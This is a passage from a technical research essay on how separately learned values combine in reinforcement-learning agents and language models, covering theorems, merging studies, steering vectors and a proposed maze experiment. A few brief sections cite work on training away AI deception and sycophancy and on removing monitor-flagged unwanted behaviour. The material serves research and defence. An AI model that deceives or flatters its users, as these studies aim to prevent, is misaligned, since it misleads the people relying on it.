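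These scores were also close to additive. Brown and Young measured the error between predicted and real choices. Random guessing had an error of 0.368, and giving every object its own score for each agent reduced it to 0.092. Scoring each object as the sum of one value for its colour and one for its shape gave an error of 0.125, which is 88 percent of the improvement that separate object scores made over random guessing.

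This is better evidence for a sum than the steering vectors provide, but it comes from an easy case. An agent that reaches a red cross gets both the red and the cross, so the two values never compete over what to do next.

The colour and shape of a goal always appeared together in training, so the network's own tendencies, not the reward, determined how the value was divided between them. In Brown and Young's model, training raises the goal's total value to a fixed level, and more noticeable features take larger shares. Under the fitted model, an agent starting from zero and trained on a red cross would assign about two thirds of the value to the shape and one third to the colour. When a second goal shared a feature with the first, the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have, which Brown and Young compare to blocking.

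The results give only modest support to shard theory's claim about path dependence. Swapping the order of two goals that shared a feature could change an agent's final preferences considerably, but order usually mattered much less than which goals the agent had trained on. Across all the agents, a model that ignored order predicted choices almost as well as the full model, scoring 0.153 against 0.151 (lower is better). A model that used only the most recent goal did much worse, at 0.204.

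## Separate and joint training in language models

Mini and colleagues had no networks trained separately on each goal to compare with their maze agent. Researchers can make this comparison with language models. They tune copies of one model on different rewards, combine the copies, and compare the result with a copy trained on all the rewards at once. Language models also come closer than most systems to meeting the conditions of the exact composition theorems.

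### Why the theorems fit

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the text so far and the action is the next token. As *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (2024) notes, the state and action fully determine the next state, which is the old text with the new token added. The reward often comes only once the response is complete, as when a program checks the answer to a maths problem. Training usually includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the model as it was before this stage of training. This setup is close to the conditions of van Niekerk and colleagues' entropy-regularized theorem.

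The theorems are a worse fit for models that act as agents. When a model searches the web, the text it gets back doesn't depend only on its own tokens, so the outcome is no longer certain.

### The rule for whole responses

Suppose first that the model chooses a whole response y in a single step. Let π_ref(y) be the probability of that response under the reference model. Tuning on a reward R looks for the policy π that maximizes

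E[R(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where τ is the temperature and KL is the average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) over responses drawn from π, as in the entropy-regularized setting. The best policy is the reference reweighted by the exponentiated reward:

π_R(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(R(y)/τ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, one can solve the equation for R(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π_R). The KL term is never negative and is 0 only when π equals π_R, so no other policy does as well.

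Now suppose there are several rewards Rᵢ, each with its own tuned model πᵢ, and weights wᵢ that are positive and add up to 1. The best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(y)/τ). Since the weights add up to 1, we can divide π_ref among the factors, which gives

π*(y) ∝ Πᵢ πᵢ(y)^wᵢ

A weighted product of the tuned models is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of their rewards. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a version that also covers other penalties. For a sum of two rewards, with both weights equal to 1, one multiplies the two tuned models and divides by the reference model.

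For example, suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, X and Y, which the reference model gives equally often. Let τ be 1.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| First reward | 2 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 1 |
| Model tuned on the first reward | 88% | 12% |
| Model tuned on the second reward | 27% | 73% |
| Product with weights of one half | 62% | 38% |

The average reward is 1 for X and 0.5 for Y. A model tuned directly on it would give X with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)), which is also 62 percent. Averaging the two models' probabilities gives 57 percent, which isn't optimal for this reward.

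The penalty is essential because it keeps information about every response in the tuned model. Shi and colleagues give an example with no penalty and four responses. Two responses each score high on one reward and low on the other, a third scores half a point on both, and a fourth scores zero on both. Each tuned model always gives the response that scores highest on its own reward, so neither model contains any information about whether the third or the fourth response is the good compromise. No method that uses only these models can reliably find it.

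But the tuned models needn't be perfect. Let 𝓛 be the largest difference, over all prompts and responses, between the log probability under a tuned model and under the best policy for its reward. If the reference's KL divergence from each of these policies is at most C, Shi and colleagues prove that the product falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C · 𝓛. This bound is useful when each component was trained on its own reward. For an influence in a jointly trained model, we would have to find its reward before we could measure 𝓛.

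### Multiplying one token at a time

Scoring every possible response is infeasible, so in practice the models are combined at each token. Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding, chooses the token with the largest weighted product of the models' probabilities. For models that share a vocabulary, this is the same as choosing the token with the largest weighted average of logits. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may perform worse than choosing among whole responses.

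We can work out what the shortcut omits by adding up the whole-response product over every response that begins the same way. (This formula isn't taken from any of the papers, but it follows from the definitions.) If x is the text so far and t is a possible next token, the exact rule is

π*(t|x) ∝ Πᵢ πᵢ(t|x)^wᵢ · C(x, t)

C(x, t) = Σ_z Πᵢ πᵢ(z|x, t)^wᵢ

where z runs over all the ways to finish the response. The factor C measures how much the models agree about what comes next. It is 1 if they give every ending the same probability, and less than 1 otherwise. Multiplying token by token treats C as 1 everywhere, so it overrates tokens after which the models would go on to write different things.

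This is the error that makes the sum of separately optimized values too high. *From r to Q* (2024) shows that a language model's logits are optimal soft values for some reward, so averaging the logits of tuned models averages separately optimized values. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) gives the recursion for those values. The value of an unfinished response is a soft maximum over the rewards of its possible endings, and each tuned model computes it for its own reward.

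The fork becomes a very small language if L and R are complete responses and M must be followed by a second token, which takes either A or B. The other settings are those of the earlier entropy-regularized version. With weights of one half, the first token has these probabilities:

| First token | Model tuned for A | Model tuned for B | Whole-response product | Token-by-token product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
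| L | 84% | under 0.1% | 42% | 3% |
| R | under 0.1% | 84% | 42% | 3% |
| M | 16% | 16% | 16% | 93% |

After M, one model would choose A as the second token and the other would choose B, so C is only 0.013 for M, compared with 1 for L and R. Including C restores the correct probabilities.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, found the same kind of error in GPT-2, an early language model. They gave it the prompts "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is", and combined its predictions to look for people who are both. They generated 200 completions and scored each both token by token and as a whole response. The token-by-token product gave too much probability to "a great guy", which starts with words that are likely after either prompt, and too little to "Carl Sagan". As a check, they asked the model directly for a favourite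 physicist and author. The probabilities from that prompt had a correlation of 0.958 with the whole-response scores, but only 0.090 with the token-by-token scores. The experiment combined two prompts to one model, not two separately tuned models, so it doesn't show how large the error is after tuning.

Chan and colleagues reduce the error with sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial texts in parallel and repeatedly reweights them toward the whole-response product. The result approaches the exact product as the number of texts grows. Better approximations sometimes improved performance on their text-generation tasks, so the error can matter in practice.

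The log-sum-exp rule is much easier to apply, because one can choose a tuned model at random, with suitable odds, and let it write the whole response. The reweighting formula implies that this method is exactly optimal for a soft maximum of the rewards. Language models can therefore solve "A or B" exactly with little extra work, while "A plus B" requires looking ahead to how each response might end.

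### Combining separately tuned models

Early work often combined the models' parameters instead of their predictions. *Rewarded soups* (2023) took weighted averages of the parameters of models tuned on different rewards, and reported trade-offs close to the best available on tasks including text generation, image captioning and simulated locomotion. The product rule doesn't predict this, because averaging parameters generally doesn't multiply probabilities. Shi and colleagues prove that, under the usual KL penalty, sometimes no such average gives the optimal policy. But if the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters does average their logits.

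In one experiment, Shi and colleagues used PPO to tune three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, one each for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Multi-objective decoding did better than averaging the models' parameters for every pair of rewards, and earned 12.8 percent more reward overall when all three were weighted equally. They also trained models directly on weighted sums of the rewards, and these did better than decoding at balancing harmlessness with humour. In a summarization task with rewards for quality and faithfulness, decoding generally did better than both parameter averaging and direct training. A model trained perfectly on the mixed reward would do at least as well as decoding, so this result partly reflects how well PPO worked.

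They also combined a model tuned for coding, one for safety and one for general quality. With nearly equal weights, the combination scored 56 on a reasoning test where no single model exceeded 50. But it scored 22 on coding, below all three components, which scored 42, 26 and 27. Giving the coding model three quarters of the weight raised its coding score to 45. So averaging logits, unlike generalized policy improvement, doesn't guarantee performance at least as good as every component's. The coding model had learned from examples instead of a reward, so the product theorem didn't strictly apply.

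*Merge and Guide* (2025) likewise concludes that merging the parameters of separately tuned models doesn't give an optimal solution. It also criticizes combining logits, because this relies too heavily on the fixed abilities of the original models and requires running all of them.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) is the most detailed recent comparison with joint training. The experimenters fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 14 million examples, then used reinforcement learning to train five experts from it for 400 steps each, in maths, coding, science, instruction following and agentic tool use. They trained another copy for 1,000 steps on the experts' five datasets mixed together.

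The experimenters combined the experts in several ways. Task arithmetic adds up the parameter changes from each expert's training and applies them to the starting model. Ties-merging first removes small changes and resolves conflicts in sign. Distillation trains a new copy to imitate the relevant expert on each prompt. The table shows average scores across nine benchmarks, with some averages calculated from the separate benchmark results.

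| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before reinforcement learning | 48.0 |
| Best single expert on average (following instructions) | 55.5 |
| Average of the five experts' parameters | 53.7 |
| Task arithmetic | 60.2 |
| Ties-merging | 61.0 |
| Distillation from the five experts | 61.6 |
| One model trained on all five domains | 61.2 |

Averaging the experts keeps only a fifth of each one's change, which may explain why it did worst among the combinations. The better methods matched joint training, but joint training took only about 10,000 GPU hours, 58 percent of what was needed to train the five experts and distil them. When the experimenters cut the experts' training to 200 steps each, so that the total number of steps matched joint training, joint training scored 4.15 points higher on average.

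The domains interfered with each other very little, and the merged models often did better than the relevant expert. For example, adding the coding expert to the maths expert raised the score on one maths test from 77.7 to 80.3. There were some exceptions, such as a coding test where the same pair scored 60.4 and the coding expert alone scored 65.0.

This is an easy case for composition because each reward applied only to prompts from its own domain. On a maths prompt, the combined model mainly needs to behave like the maths expert, and no second reward favours a different response. This setup resembles training on two versions of the fork that each contain one good. Shi and colleagues' experiments are a harder test because several rewards applied to the same response.

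Similar scores also don't show that the jointly trained model contains anything like the five experts. *To Mix or To Merge* found that merging the experts' parameters mostly preserved their original abilities, while joint training and distillation produced abilities less like theirs. Multi-task training also greatly reduced the model's ability to check the steps of its own work. Two models can therefore reach the same average score in different ways, and a rule that describes the merged experts may not describe the jointly trained model.

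### Combining vectors inside one model

Researchers mostly use steering vectors to study parts of a single language model, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze network. Researchers usually make these vectors from texts with and without a trait. Vectors for character traits are often called persona vectors.

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as using similes or a formal tone. They tested two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. For each trait, they looked for the layer and strength that expressed it best while keeping the text coherent. They then applied two vectors at once in several ways. Another language model rated trait expression and coherence from 0 to 100.

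| How they combined two vectors | Qwen: change in trait expression | Qwen: coherence | Llama: change in trait expression | Llama: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, after removing any overlap | −28.5 | 36.8 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Each at its own layer | −26.6 | 40.5 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Average at tuned strengths | −29.9 | 47.9 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Average at equal lengths, layer 20 | −20.1 | 75.9 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

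Every method weakened the traits compared with using one vector alone, and one trait often dominated the other. With four vectors, most methods produced no net expression of the requested traits. Averaging the vectors applies less of each, which may explain part of the loss. But the traits also weakened when each vector kept its full strength at its own layer, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

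Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, had more success with simple addition. They used four models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Their vectors included one that changed the language of the answer and one that made it shorter. They made the second by comparing 540 prompts with versions that added an instruction such as "Be concise". Each vector worked only at suitable layers and strengths. The language vector worked best in earlier layers and the conciseness vector in middle ones. When they applied each vector at its own best layer, the model could answer briefly and in the requested language.

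Kang and colleagues link this to the angles between the vectors. The vectors that combined well were nearly perpendicular, so adding one hardly changes how far the activity extends in the direction of the other. The vectors for language and conciseness became more similar in later layers, where combining them was less reliable.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Subbiah and colleagues considered only layers 16 and 20, and when two traits worked best at the same layer, they moved one vector down by a single layer. Their traits were also styles of writing, which probably overlap more than language and length do. But their results suggest that orthogonality isn't enough, because the traits still weakened in both models when they removed the overlap between vectors that shared a best layer.

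One likely reason is that the rest of the network isn't linear. *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) attributes interference to one vector shifting the activity that later vectors act on. A vector made from ordinary activity may have a different effect on the shifted activity.

Some researchers average the vectors to keep the total change small. *BILLY* (2025) combines several personas this way for creative writing. According to *SYNC* (2026), summing vectors can damage a model's general language ability, which limits how many one can add. *SYNC* also describes earlier experiments in which combined vectors were less reliable than single ones and sometimes suppressed a behaviour completely. Averaging N vectors and multiplying by α is the same as adding them all at a strength of α/N, so averaging and summing are the same rule of composition applied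 at different strengths.

None of these experiments settles whether a model's own influences are additive. As with the maze vectors, two edits could combine well in a network without separate influences, and additivity in the logits may not show up in a judge's ratings, just as it may not show up in probabilities. The experimenters also chose the traits and made the vectors from contrasting texts or prompts. A model can learn several languages by predicting text, without any reward, so even if vectors for language and conciseness added cleanly, that would be little evidence about influences that formed under one reward.

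### Training that works only in some contexts

Observations about training are closer to shard theory's claim that influences depend on context. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from a research team at Anthropic, reports that efforts to shape the character of Claude, the company's language model, often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. We would expect this if training mostly strengthened influences that are active only in situations like those in training.

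However, it is weak evidence for gates, because a network with no separable influences can also learn a response to one kind of prompt and fail to extend it to others. To distinguish these explanations, one would have to find an internal component that produces the new behaviour and show that it is present but inactive on other prompts. Character training may also use examples or documents instead of a reward, in which case it provides little evidence about influences shaped by one reward.

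Training doesn't always have such narrow effects. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents design training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents hadn't used and in long simulated conversations, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. A shard theorist could say that the training opened gates in more contexts, but that explanation would fit almost any result unless someone measured the gates.

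The evidence that composition works well in language models therefore comes almost entirely from separately optimized models, each with a known reward or training task. The vector experiments and character training observations concern single models, but they haven't identified an influence formed by a shared reward or measured what its scores represent.

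## An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive experiment would compare separately and jointly trained agents in mazes small enough for us to calculate the true values. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, so we propose it here. Our predictions come from calculations, not experimental results.

### The mazes

Each maze is a version of the fork. At the first junction, one corridor leads to A, another leads to B, and a third leads to a second junction where the agent can take either A or B. Each good gives a reward of 1, and taking one ends the episode. The delay is the number of extra steps through the third corridor. With a discount of 0.9, a delay of one step gives the familiar values of 1, 1 and 0.9, ignoring the walk shared by all three routes. The layout and corridor lengths vary, and the third corridor is sometimes the shortest, so the agent can't simply learn to avoid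 it.

The corridors need doors that close behind the agent. Without them, an agent that had stepped toward A could turn back and fetch B two steps late, so a separately optimized component for B would score L at 0.81 instead of 0. The sum for L would then be 1.81, higher than the 1.8 for M, and the mistake the experiment is designed to detect would disappear.

Some training mazes contain only A, some only B and some both. The test forks contain both, in layouts new to the agent. With a delay of k steps, M is worth 0.9ᵏ, but the sum of the separate optima is twice that. An agent that follows this sum will choose M at delays of up to six steps, but not at seven or more. A delay of four steps separates the two predictions best, because M is then worth 0.66 and its summed score is 1.31, each about a third away from L's score of 1.

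Two control mazes help to rule out other reasons for choosing M. In one, A and B lie on the same square at the end of the third corridor, and the agent gets both. In the other, the second junction offers two copies of A instead of A and B. Four simple rules then lead to four different patterns of choice at a delay of four steps:

| Rule | Fork | Both goods on one square | Two copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|
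| Use the true values | L or R | M | L or R |
| Add the separate optima | M | M | L or R |
| Take the maximum of the separate optima | L or R | L or R | L or R |
| Go where there are most objects | M | M | M |

### The four agents

| Agent | Structure | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | Two networks, whose scores the agent adds only when tested | A alone for one network, B alone for the other |
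| Split-reward | Two heads on shared layers; the agent acts on their sum | A for one head and B for the other, under the policy they share |
| Total-reward | The same two heads and the same sum | A plus B, through the error of the sum |
| Undivided | One network of about the same size | A plus B |

The separate and split-reward agents serve as calibration, since we know what their components should be. If the separate agent doesn't choose M at the forks, something is wrong with the mazes or the training. Both agents should train with the two goods present in half of the episodes. The split-reward agent needs this because a head trained without ever encountering a competing good would become separately optimized.

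For the total-reward and undivided agents, the share of episodes that contain both goods should be 0, 1, 10 or 50 percent. This tests the co-activation argument. If each head of the total-reward agent can detect only its own good, the formula derived earlier predicts how long the mistake will last:

| Share of episodes with both goods | Summed score for M, relative to its true value | Longest delay at which the agent chooses M |
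|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 6 steps |
| 1% | 1.96 | 6 steps |
| 10% | 1.69 | 4 steps |
| 50% | 1.20 | 1 step |

These figures assume the agent tries every action equally often. A second version of the total-reward agent should let both heads observe the whole maze, so they can learn the correct total for every combination of goods.

The 1 percent condition matters because training barely penalizes the mistake there. Choosing M at a delay of one step reduces the reward by 0.1 in one episode out of a hundred, or by 0.001 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would call the mazes with a single good "non-distinguishing", because the policy that follows the wrong values is also optimal for the right ones.

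The first round should use entropy-regularized Q-learning, so that the logits are values divided by the temperature. A second round should use PPO, the method that produced the maze network. PPO's logits don't have to measure values, so the predicted delays may not hold. The agent may still choose M more often than it does in the control with two copies of A.

### What to measure

The choice at unseen forks is the simplest measure. The next one is the interaction between the goods in the logits. For each action a, compare four versions of the same maze:

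I(a) = z_AB(a) − z_A(a) − z_B(a) + z_0(a)

where z is the logit and the subscripts mean that the maze contains both goods, only A, only B or neither. Because logits have an arbitrary constant in each state, the useful number is I(M) − I(L). Dividing it by z_A(L) − z_A(R), which is what one unit of A is worth in logits, puts it on the scale of the rewards.

A correct agent should show an interaction on the fork, because the true values contain one. The true interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 for L and 0.9 − 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.9 for M. The sum of separate optima gives 0 for both, so perfect additivity is a mistake on the fork, even though it would look like good evidence for independent influences. Entropy regularization changes the target a little. At a temperature of 0.1 with a uniform default policy, the true interaction is −0.78. When both goods lie on one square, the true interaction is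 0, so a correct agent should show no interaction in that maze.

This measure can also reveal errors that don't show in the agent's choices. If each head detects only its own good, the interaction is 0 however the agent is trained. If both goods are present in half the episodes, such an agent correctly avoids M at a delay of four steps but learns to undervalue M when only one good is present.

Another test is to remove the influence for B and record the scores for all three actions, not just the action chosen. It is best to record them at the first junction, before the agent moves on. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient Routing* that removing one part of a policy can leave another part controlling states it never controlled during training, where there is no reason to expect it to do well.

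Changing the reward weights tests whether the components are useful for composition. Suppose a unit of A is now worth 2 and a unit of B is still worth 1. The policy for A alone earns 2 on the fork and the policy for B alone earns 1, so generalized policy improvement (GPI) guarantees at least 2 if it evaluates both policies accurately. The table shows the results when the agent instead doubles the A component's scores and adds them to the other components' scores. The two total-reward agents have unlabeled heads, so each doubles the scores of one head.

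| Components | Weighted scores for L, R and M | Choice | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately optimized | 2, 1, 2.7 | M, then A | 1.8 |
| Split-reward, with a coin toss in the second state | 2, 1, 1.35 | L | 2 |
| Total-reward, even split | 1.5, 1.5, 1.35 | L or R | 1.5 |
| Total-reward, lopsided split | 1.2, 1.2, 1.75 | M, then either good | 1.35 |

Only the split-reward agent reaches the GPI floor. The separate agent's components are exactly right for their own goods, but the agent falls short because it adds old scores instead of evaluating the old policies for the new reward.

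The experimenter can test whether reconstructed rewards are stable by varying the delay, as described earlier, and then the goods at the second junction.

Finally, three groups of agents should train on the same episodes in different orders: A first, B first, or mixed. All three should finish with an identical mixed block, so that any difference between them comes from the earlier order and not from what they practised last. Much larger differences between groups than between random seeds within a group would support shard theorists' claim about path dependence.

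### What each hypothesis predicts

The numbers in this table are for a delay of one step, after training that includes both goods often enough for the agent to learn about them. The first row is the exception, because its hypothesis is that the influences trained mostly apart.

| Hypothesis about the influences | Choice at forks | Interaction at M | Scores for L, R and M without the influence for B | What would refute it |
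|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separately optimized | M | 0 | 1, 0, 0.9 | Capable agents reliably choose L or R |
| Shared-policy values, one for each good | L or R | −0.9 | 1, 0, and 0.9 times the chance that the agent takes A after M | The remaining score for M has nothing to do with how often the agent takes A |
| Arbitrary shares of a correct total | L or R | −0.9 | Different from seed to seed | Removal has the same effect in every seed |
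| No separable influences | L or R | −0.9 | No removal affects one good alone | A part found in some mazes predicts the effect of removing it in others |

Reconstructed rewards are another check, because they should be stable for each influence under the first hypothesis and for the whole agent under the other three.

The most informative result would come from the undivided agent that never encountered both goods in the same training episode. None of the theorems predicts what it will do at its first fork, because nothing in its structure makes it add values. If it chooses M at delays of up to six steps but not at seven, and passes the control with two copies of A, it behaves like a sum of separate optima. If it chooses L or R at the fork but M when both goods share a square, it has generalized to the true values, and the theorem about sums would predict its behavior poorly. As the share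 of episodes with both goods rises, the mistake should disappear in either case, and the share at which it does would show how much joint experience a network needs to avoid it.

### Finding influences in an undivided network

Only the tests that remove or reweight influences require identifying them first. Choices and interactions can be measured without this step, so the experiment can produce a result for the undivided agent even if it fails. One could search for influences with steering vectors, or with Drori's method of looking for recurring directions in the training updates. The search and the tests should use different sets of mazes, and removing random directions of the same size should have much less effect than removing the identified influences.

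The search should also look for dispositions rather than capabilities. Cloud and colleagues distinguish a capability, such as computing the shortest path to a square, from a disposition, which determines whether the agent follows that path. The two influences in a maze agent probably share most of their path-finding, and removing the shared part would stop the agent from reaching either good.

Gradient routing avoids the search because experimenters choose in advance which parts of the network will learn what. The whole network still produces the output, but each training example updates only the chosen parts. Cloud and colleagues tried this on an agent much like the total-reward agent. It moved around a five-by-five grid that always contained a diamond square and a ghost square, and reaching either one earned a reward of 1. A learned gate mixed the outputs of two small networks, and a linear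 layer turned the mixture into logits, so this was a gated sum. When the experimenters had a label for the square that ended an episode, they updated only the network assigned to that kind of square and trained the gate to select it. After training, fixing the gate on the diamond network steered the agent toward diamonds. Gradient routing beat the methods they compared it with even when they could observe only 1 percent of the squares.

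They also tried leaving out each ingredient in turn. Networks with the gate but no routing did not specialize reliably. Networks with routing but a gate fixed at one half specialized early in training, but on average the effect faded. This is some evidence against the idea that one reward naturally produces one influence for each good. But both squares were present in every episode, and in that case we would expect the reward to leave the split undetermined. Nobody seems to have tried a similar network on episodes that mostly contain one goal.

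The labels give the agent information that ordinary training does not provide, and on the fork they have the same effect as separate rewards. (The following calculation isn't from the paper.) Suppose the two heads of a total-reward agent start at 0 and learn from their shared error, but each episode updates only the head for the good that the agent took. Every episode that starts with L ends in A, so the A head learns a score of 1 for L and the other head stays at 0. If the agent takes A three times in four after choosing M, the A head gets three quarters of the updates for M. It ends at 0.675 and the other head at 0.225, which are the values that the split-reward agent would learn. The values match only if the two goods are worth the same after M. If A were worth more there, the A head's score would keep rising and the other head's would keep falling, although their total would stay correct.

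Gradient routing can test whether a search method finds influences, although it can't show whether ordinary training creates them, because it builds them in. Experimenters could use it to plant known influences in some networks, mix these with ordinarily trained ones, and give them all to researchers who don't know which are which. If the researchers can't find the planted influences, their failure to find any in an ordinary network is very weak evidence that it has none.

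Larger experiments suggest that planting them is feasible, though with a drawback. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, added two sets of parameters to language models with up to 8 billion parameters and trained them with reinforcement learning. They let responses flagged by a monitor update only one set. Removing that set largely removed the unwanted behaviour, but without this routing, the added parameters did not localize it. Removal sometimes reduced performance on the intended task, perhaps because the removed set also contained useful learning. The earlier paper *Gradient Routing* had suggested that a routed part also absorbs related learning from unlabelled examples, but Ward and colleagues describe their own evidence for this as weak.

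*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports more serious problems in language models that learned repeated text in one group of neurons and everything else in another. These models performed worse than a standard model even before any neurons were removed, and removing the memorization neurons did more damage as training went on. The experiment should therefore compare the planted networks with ordinary ones of equal ability.

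Two details of the training code could also spoil the separation. The first is where gradients are blocked. Cloud and colleagues blocked them at the activations. According to *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), this changes the gradients of all the remaining parameters and lets more information leak between the parts. Blocking the parameter updates directly is less disruptive. The second is gradient clipping, which shrinks all the gradients when their combined size is too large. *After Cooperation Is Learned* (2026) shows that a blocked part can still affect the others through clipping, because its gradients count toward the combined size, so the experiment should clip each part separately or not at all.

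### Seeds, weak agents and unfamiliar mazes

Training a single network of each kind would prove little. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in five-by-five mazes. In one experiment, 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem. Many preferred the line and others the gem, although they differed only in random seed. The main reason seems to be that yellow appears in both the red and green channels of an image, and each agent relied on one or the other. The experiment should therefore give A and B separate colour channels and swap their colours between runs.

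With 100 seeds for each condition, an observed rate near 50 percent has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to test the predictions above, but 100 seeds are too few to find rare agents. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found several kinds of behaviour in only one of 512 agents, and it would take about 1,500 seeds to have a 95 percent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one agent in 500. Each run on their simplified mazes took about 40 GPU minutes. At that rate, 100 seeds for every condition, including both versions of the total-reward agent, would take about 1,000 GPU hours, not counting the different training orders and the PPO round.

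They also measured ability separately from preference, using average episode length. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96. Measuring episode length in mazes with only one good would similarly identify agents that choose M only because they haven't finished learning. Such agents might choose M at any delay, whereas the sum of separate optima predicts that the choice changes between six and seven steps.

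Equal training time may not give equal ability. In *Inductive biases of neural network modularity in spatial navigation*, undivided agents needed about ten times the usual training to learn how far to rely on what they observed, and they still generalized worse than modular agents. The undivided agents in the mazes should therefore keep training well after their returns level off. If their choices at the forks are still changing when training stops, the result reflects slow learning more than how influences combine.

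Unfamiliar inputs are hardest to rule out as an explanation when the agent has never seen both goods together, because the fork is then new in more than one way. Training mazes could include worthless objects, so that the agent is at least used to seeing a mixture of objects. The experimenter could also test the agent in mazes with one good and a worthless object of a new colour. If these mazes disrupt the agent's choices as much as the forks do, its choice of M is not evidence of a sum.

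Accidental pickups are a smaller problem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that an agent heading for one object stepped on another about 20 percent of the time, so they treated choosing an object 80 percent of the time as a full preference. Cloud and colleagues found that an agent steered toward diamonds would still walk onto a ghost square that lay on its shortest path. The fork's separate corridors prevent such accidental pickups.

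### Partial precedents

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared something like the separate agent with an undivided one. Their agents had to keep four internal levels, comparable to hunger or thirst, near a target by moving between resources on a grid. The modular agent had one network for each need and added the networks' scores. The two agents had about the same number of parameters. The undivided agent needed a long period of random exploration to do well, while the modular one did as well or better with almost none. Halfway through training, the experimenters fixed one level at an unfamiliar value. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, but the undivided agent did not clearly recover. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), the later journal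 article, reports similar advantages in changing environments and as the number of needs grows.

These results don't show that adding separate optima is safe in general. Each module learned by ordinary deep Q-learning, which should produce the familiar overestimate, but the discount was only 0.5. At that discount, M would score 0.5 under each of the fork's two components, so its total would only tie with L. Dulberg and colleagues chose this discount because it worked best for the undivided agent.

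The two agents also had different rewards. If dᵢ is how far level i is from its target, each module's reward was the reduction in dᵢ², while the undivided agent's reward was the reduction in the square root of Σᵢ dᵢ⁴. Suppose all four levels start 4.5 below target, as they did in the experiment, and one rises by 1. The module for that level receives 20.25 − 12.25 = 8, but the undivided agent receives only 3.3. It would receive 8 if the other three levels were already on target. So the undivided agent was not maximizing the sum of the modules' rewards, which may explain some of the difference in behaviour. The proposed experiment keeps the total reward the same for both agents.

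Psychologists have asked whether people reuse old policies as GPI predicts. Tomov and colleagues found in 2021 that people tend to solve new tasks with solutions from earlier ones. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025) followed this up with 38 people in a brain scanner in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*. Each trial showed the prices of three kinds of gem, and the participant chose one of four cities. Each city had a fixed collection of gems, which participants did not know at first. Under the training prices, the best choice was always one of the same two cities. The test prices were new and favoured the other two, but the better of the two familiar choices was always nearly as good.

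A GPI agent that stored only the two successful policies would keep choosing between those cities. The participants chose one of them on 69 percent of test trials, compared with 50 percent expected by chance, and 93 percent of those choices were the better of the two. Given the prices and gem counts, always choosing the best city would earn 180 per trial, GPI 165 and random choice 77. The participants earned 147.

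The scans also partly fit GPI. Activity in visual and prefrontal areas carried information about the old policies during the new tasks, but the researchers could not detect the gem counts that successor features would require. On one of the four test tasks, choices were split evenly between the city GPI predicted and the best city, which might mean that some people judged new prices by their similarity to old ones. Poor memory is another possible explanation, since people who remembered the less successful cities less accurately also reused the old policies more.

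The study provides evidence about the maximum rule when people have learned policies for separate, clearly displayed rewards. It can't show how people add values, because each trial had only one decision, with no later choice where the old policies could conflict. Replacing one city with a route to a second choice would turn the game into a fork and test whether people also overrate an option that keeps both goods available.
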